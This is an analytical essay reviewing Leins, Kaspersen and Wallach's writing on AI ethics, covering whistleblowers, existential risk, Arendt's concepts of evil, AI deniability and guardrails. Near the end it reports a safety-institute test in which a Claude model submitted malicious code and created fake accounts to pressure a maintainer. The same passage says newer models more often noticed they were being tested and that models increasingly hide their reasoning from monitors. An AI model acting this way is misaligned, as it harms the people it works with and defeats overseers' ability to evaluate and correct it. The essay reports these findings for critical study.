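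Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly used AI, but only 37 percent attributed any operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. AI may still have been useful to the rest. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 32 percent said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The few companies that profited most had redesigned how people work. This fits Leins and Kaspersen's advice to invest in organisational culture, though they offered it as an alternative to AI.

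Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain the gap in much the same way. They call AI transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, as Prospect notes, so it is possible to think both that some AI products are worthless and that the technology is transformative.

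People who dismiss AI as hype also give up some of the influence that Leins and Kaspersen want them to have. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the political left has talked itself into mocking and ignoring AI, leaving others to debate its future.

### Speaking out in 2026

The charge of silence also needs revising, because AI insiders now speak out much more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Stanciuc (2026) quotes both in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

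The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also quit in October. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

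But Coxon and Robinson spoke out as they left, so their cases tell us little about what people can say if they want to stay. A dispute from the same weeks is more worrying. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "significant breach of trust". It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three denied any wrongdoing in an open letter and wrote that communications about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". As with Gebru, outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but employees who remain may become more cautious either way.

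American law gives AI whistleblowers limited protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal rules for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

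SB 53 protects some whistleblowers in California, but only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, still pending in August 2026, would protect employees who disclose any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed its financial whistleblower laws only after Enron and the 2008 crash, and they want it to act sooner this time. Leins and Kaspersen did not develop this part of the parallel with finance, though it is the most useful part.

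### Existential risk as a framing

Coxon and Hubinger fear that AI could kill everyone, a subject Leins and Kaspersen treat with suspicion. An *existential risk* is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Long-termism* is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In the June 2022 essay, Leins and Kaspersen call both "particular framings that prioritize certain values" and suggest that some AI funding may exist to support them. They consider these framings contested "with good reason", but don't give the reason.

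Other writers share this suspicion. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists work that questions the motives and scientific standing of claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debate to the vision in 1990s science fiction, whose continuing influence they find scandalous. Bender told Leins in the 2024 podcast that so-called long-term risks are "fantasies".

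By 2023 Leins and Kaspersen were less dismissive of existential-risk talk. In their Carnegie Council essay with Wallach, they recalled having "lamented" it as a distraction from nearer problems, then added that fear of AGI is perhaps a metaphor for the evil purposes people use AI for. They also wrote that nobody fully understands "what can and cannot be controlled", which is close to what worries safety researchers.

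Those researchers mean it literally. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His number is a personal judgment, and other experts would give a much lower one. But people don't have to accept long-termism to care about a danger that could arrive within ten years, since most people now alive would face it.

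Knowing who funds a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but it can't settle whether the claim is true. The resignations also fit poorly with the idea that talk of existential risk mainly serves AI's funders, because Coxon gave up a career in the industry over that risk. One of his complaints, that private companies should not make such decisions alone, is very close to the question of who decides who decides.

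### Licences, laboratories, funding and a say

Leins and Kaspersen propose that computer scientists and engineers who work on AI should need a licence and follow a code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. This could help those who are afraid to speak out, because they could refuse an order by citing a duty that an outside body enforces. But executives usually decide when to launch a product, and a licence for engineers would not bind them. It is also unclear what an exam would test, since Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that there are no agreed methods for assessing AI's effects. The US national body for engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, which suggests that a licence has to be compulsory.

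They also support Gary Marcus's call for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Researchers at the AI laboratory could study the limits of AI without depending on a company for money or computing power. However, particle physics has few immediate commercial or military uses, so governments have less reason to keep results from each other. An AI laboratory would face pressure for secrecy. Secrecy would sometimes be justified, such as when researchers find a way to attack computer systems.

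The European Commission has also used the phrase for a different purpose. In February 2025 it described its planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models, as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The gigafactories would give more scientists and companies access to computing power, which Marcus would probably welcome. But they are meant to make Europe more competitive, and nothing in the plan specifically protects dissent.

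Leins and Kaspersen's vaguest proposal is a "new funding framework". They do not say who would pay or who would choose the projects. Governments have their own priorities, so public money alone would not remove the problem. Several independent funders would probably help more, because a researcher who offends one could turn to another.

Finally, they want the people whom AI affects to have a say in how others build and use it. They cite an architect's plea to stop building see-through stairs, because people wear skirts. A more varied design team would probably have caught that mistake. Saunders-Hastings raises a harder problem, which is that people can attend every meeting and still have no power over the result. In the podcast, Bender gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that builds language technology with data from its own community and decides who else may use it.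 The community has real power because it holds something the developers need. That is harder to arrange for a general-purpose model with users all over the world, because someone would first have to decide who speaks for them.

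## Whether AI automates the banality and radicality of evil

The 2022 essays are mostly about people who see AI's faults and keep quiet. *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?*, a June 2023 essay by Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach, is about people who stop asking questions. It applies two ideas from Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, to generative AI.

### What Arendt meant

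The phrase *banality of evil* comes from Arendt's 1963 book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She blamed his crimes on "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity. The phrase occurs only once in the main text, according to Public Seminar's *Arendt Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015), so readers have had to work out much of its meaning themselves.

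Arendt used "thoughtlessness" to mean an inability to see anything from another person's point of view. She once explained it with a story that a reviewer retells in The American Interest (2014). A German peasant saw starving Russian prisoners eat pig feed and concluded that they were subhuman. It did not occur to him that anyone that hungry would do the same.

Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach describe banality differently, as doing evil by "following instructions unquestioningly". That is closer to the view of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Arendt rejected Milgram's reading because she held that "obedience and support are the same" and that Eichmann had taken part willingly.

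The main dispute is whether Eichmann was thoughtless in any sense. The philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied his writings and interviews from Argentina, where he hid after the war. He said there in 1957 that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. Stangneth told Beckerman, in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, that a murderous machine needs engineers as well as cogs, and that Eichmann was an engineer who pretended to be a cog. Richard Wolin is harsher, arguing in Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil* that Arendt had made up her mind about Eichmann months before the trial began.

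Arendt's defenders reply that she had already read some of the worst Argentine passages, and that a man can have firm convictions without ever considering how they look to anyone else. Even the reviewer in The American Interest thinks she probably underestimated Eichmann's convictions. But Formosa points out in *Is Radical Evil Banal?* that the banality of evil can still be a sound concept if Eichmann, its best-known example, doesn't fit it, and Stangneth herself calls the concept indispensable.

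Arendt wrote about *radical evil* in an earlier book, *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She took the term from Immanuel Kant, who used it for the human tendency to put self-interest above morality, but she gave it a new meaning. For Arendt, radical evil appears with "a system in which all men have become equally superfluous". The Nazis treated camp inmates as having no value even as tools, whereas someone who exploits a worker at least thinks the worker is useful. Formosa sets out the three steps by which Arendt thought a regime makes people superfluous: it takes away their legal rights, then any chance to make a moral choice, and finally their individuality.

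Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach write that banality "is slowly being transformed into radical evil", as if banality were an early stage of radical evil. Formosa's account makes better sense of the two ideas. Radical evil describes what the Nazis did to people, and banality explains why someone like Eichmann might take part.

### Obedience and deniability

The essay's argument about banality has four steps:

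- Generative AI produces falsehoods with great confidence, and people in awe of it are inclined to believe them.
- People who believe it come to follow it without question.
- Institutions that hand information and decisions to AI can blame it when something goes wrong, much as companies hire consultants to justify what they already wanted to do.
- Ordinary people in such institutions can then do serious harm without intending to.

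There is good evidence that a confident tone makes people more likely to agree with an AI system. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. This supports the first two steps, but also suggests developers can reduce the problem by changing how a system words its answers.

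People defer on moral questions too. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The participants first read advice from ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted their answers even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and 80 percent thought they would have answered the same way without it. But changing one's mind about a hypothetical case is very different from carrying out a harmful order.

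The evidence for deniability is more striking. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*. In one task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could leave the reporting to a machine and choose its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 84 percent cheated. They never had to tell the machine to lie, but most presumably knew that choosing profit would lead it to misreport, so they were using the machine to avoid feeling responsible rather than failing to think.

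Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach connect deniability with what the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls *moral outsourcing*, which means blaming an algorithm for harms that people caused. Chowdhury argues that nobody would say "my racist toaster", yet people talk about racist AI as if nobody had built it.

*In the loop, out of sync* complicates this picture with two online experiments involving 780 participants. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the AI's rating was about the same whether the human was in, on or out of the loop. The ratings of the three human parties changed considerably when the human was out of the loop,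 and the nurse's changed most. But all four ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only supervised.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system responded to the relevant reasons and whether its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Failures in these respects shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board but did not change the nurse's rating. The researchers call this shift pronounced, but it is small by the usual benchmarks.

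Participants were reacting to one invented case, but their answers suggest that institutions may not need to blame the algorithm, because they can blame the person working with it. Participants held a nurse who merely supervises about as responsible as one who must approve every decision, though the supervising nurse usually has less control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

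The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how little AI this takes. From 2015, it used averaged income data to accuse welfare recipients of being overpaid, and it wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission found in July 2023, a month after the essay appeared, that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The software did simple arithmetic and had no persuasive powers. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method needed a change in the law, so some officials had good reason to doubt it. The scheme is better explained by Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness than by obedience to a machine, because it treated people as debts on a list and too few officials considered what it was like to receive a letter demanding money.

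### Redundant work and superfluous people

The argument about radical evil starts from the claim that much AI is meant to make human effort redundant. AI needs no salary, sick leave or rights. It is replacing creative and meaningful work as well as drudgery, and most of the gains go to people who are already rich. Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach conclude that institutions come to see people as "datapoints" in a machine for cutting costs, which moves society towards treating people as superfluous.

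The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours.

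Use of AI was still limited in 2026, when 16 percent of US employees used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). At Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). So AI had not made most work redundant by 2026, but it is improving so fast that these figures are weak evidence about 2030.

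But even if AI takes over most work, losing a job is not the same as becoming superfluous in Arendt's sense. Nobody needs a pensioner's labour, but pensioners can vote, own property and sue the government. The Nazis took those rights from their victims, and not to save money. In a 1946 letter that appears in Public Seminar's *Thought Defying Evil* (2013), Arendt stressed that they had ignored economic usefulness altogether and that the deportations had badly damaged their war effort. A company that replaces its staff to cut costs may treat them badly, but Arendt thought such a motive could not explain radical evil.

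The authors partly accept this. They write that eliminating jobs is "arguably evil" if nobody solves the problem of how people will then get what they need to live well. On this view, whether it is evil depends on a political choice about income, and a country could automate a great deal of work while ensuring that people have enough to live well.

They leave out a better argument for their conclusion. Workers have power partly because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them. The pensioner's rights would then become less secure too, since they depend on institutions having reasons to listen to voters. Arendt likewise warned that economic and political events were constantly making masses of people superfluous, and that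 "totalitarian solutions" would remain tempting wherever governments could not relieve misery decently. That passage supports the essay better than anything it quotes from her. But it describes a danger that follows mass redundancy if politics fails, and redundancy alone is not radical evil.

### Does this deserve the word "evil"?

Philosophers disagree about whether evil requires intent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013). Todd Calder thinks an evildoer must intend significant harm, which would rule out most of what the essay describes. Claudia Card requires only that the harm be intolerable, reasonably foreseeable and the result of inexcusable wrongdoing, so good intentions are no defence. But by intolerable she means harm that makes a victim's life not worth living, such as severe suffering or going without food. A chatbot's wrong answer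 about tax usually does not cause such harm. Robodebt may have caused it for some people, and relatives of recipients who killed themselves gave evidence to the commission.

Chignell (2019), in *Evil, Unintelligibility, Radicality*, warns that calling lesser wrongs evil weakens the term for the cases that warrant it. Calling AI evil can also make responsibility harder to assign, because it is itself a kind of moral outsourcing. Tomaino (2024), in *Must Orthodoxy Be Unconsciousness?*, proposes that blame for harm within a bureaucracy should depend on how much people know and how freely they act. By that standard, a manager who has read the failure reports is much more to blame than a clerk who has not.

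Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach know that the comparison is dangerous. They write that AI developers are not committing evil as Eichmann did, that AI systems are not like gas chambers, and that they do not want to trivialise Nazism. These disclaimers would be enough if they used Arendt only to discuss thoughtlessness. But near the end they write that companies, investors and developers are becoming enablers of radical evil and that this "is exactly what is happening". Generative AI is not causing any of Formosa's three steps, so the claim is too strong even with the disclaimers.

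Their opening also wrongly states that George Orwell coined the word "totalitarianism" while merely imagining such a regime. According to Fisichella's *Totalitarismo*, the adjective first appeared in an article by the Italian journalist Giovanni Amendola on 12 May 1923, and the noun in one by Lelio Basso on 2 January 1925. Both were writing about Italian fascism while living under it. The Orwell passage in the essay comes from "The Prevention of Literature", which Tearle's *A Summary and Analysis of George Orwell's 'The Prevention of Literature'* (2021) dates to January 1946.

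The mistake does not affect the argument much, but the essay's use of Orwell does. He was writing about *organised* lying, in which a state falsifies the record and its supporters go along with it. No one organises a chatbot's errors in this way. Forti's *Totalitarianism* gives the usual definition of the word, in which a single party takes over the state and subjugates society through terror and ideology. Such a party could certainly use generative AI to produce lies more easily, but totalitarianism would still require the party.

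### The leaded petrol analogy

The essay's most useful comparison is with leaded petrol. Adding lead prevented engine knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol, knew lead was poisonous because it had made him ill. Safer solutions existed, but leaded petrol was very profitable, and governments acted late. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road cars in 1996.

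AI fits part of the leaded petrol analogy well. It solves real problems, makes some people very rich, and was widely adopted before laws came. Leins and Kaspersen are slightly wrong to think that engineers developed substitutes for lead only after legislators stepped in. Engineers in the 1920s already knew that adding alcohol to petrol stopped knocking. This makes the analogy stronger, because the industry had a safer choice from the start.

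But for AI the safer choice is often less clear. Alcohol did the same job as lead, whereas no single substitute does everything a general-purpose model does, though a simpler program or a trained person may be enough for particular tasks. The harm is also harder to measure. Doctors could find lead in a blood sample, and average levels in Americans fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and 1991. Nobody has a comparable test for weakened judgment or loneliness. Removing lead from petrol cost drivers little, but withholding AI could mean losing medical and scientific advances.

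The essay also compares AI's potential harms with those of the atomic bomb and the ban on the insecticide DDT. The DDT example works against its argument, since the harm mentioned is that the ban may have led to more deaths from malaria.

### Who should set the guardrails?

Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach conclude that generative AI "should not be empowered" until it has substantial guardrails that independent reviewers can examine. They want industry to help develop these guardrails but not to dictate which are needed. They disagree with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued in 2023 that companies should agree on guardrails first "to avoid a race to the bottom", and that governments could then build regulation around them. In his view, "there is no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible".

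Schmidt had a point, since companies know their own models best and a badly informed rule can be useless or harmful. But governments can hire people who understand AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in the same year, and its staff test the most advanced models. An agreement among competitors also does little to prevent a race if any of them can leave it.

The essay was also too pessimistic about testing. It said in June 2023 that "we currently lack the tools" to test what generative AI can do, but the group that later became METR, an independent evaluator, had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release that March. Those early tests were crude, and much better ones exist now.

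Their worry that AI would outgrow people's ability to understand it has held up better. In a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Some safeguards were off during the test, so it does not show how the released product behaves. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often remarked that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. The institute also warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

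Outside reviewers also depend on what companies let them see and publish. METR had access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was real scrutiny, and METR separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

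The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is weaker than what the essay demands. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company can keep this promise and still release a model that no outsider has approved. The US Senate draft, with its power to block unsafe models, would come closer to what Leins, Kaspersen and Wallach want.
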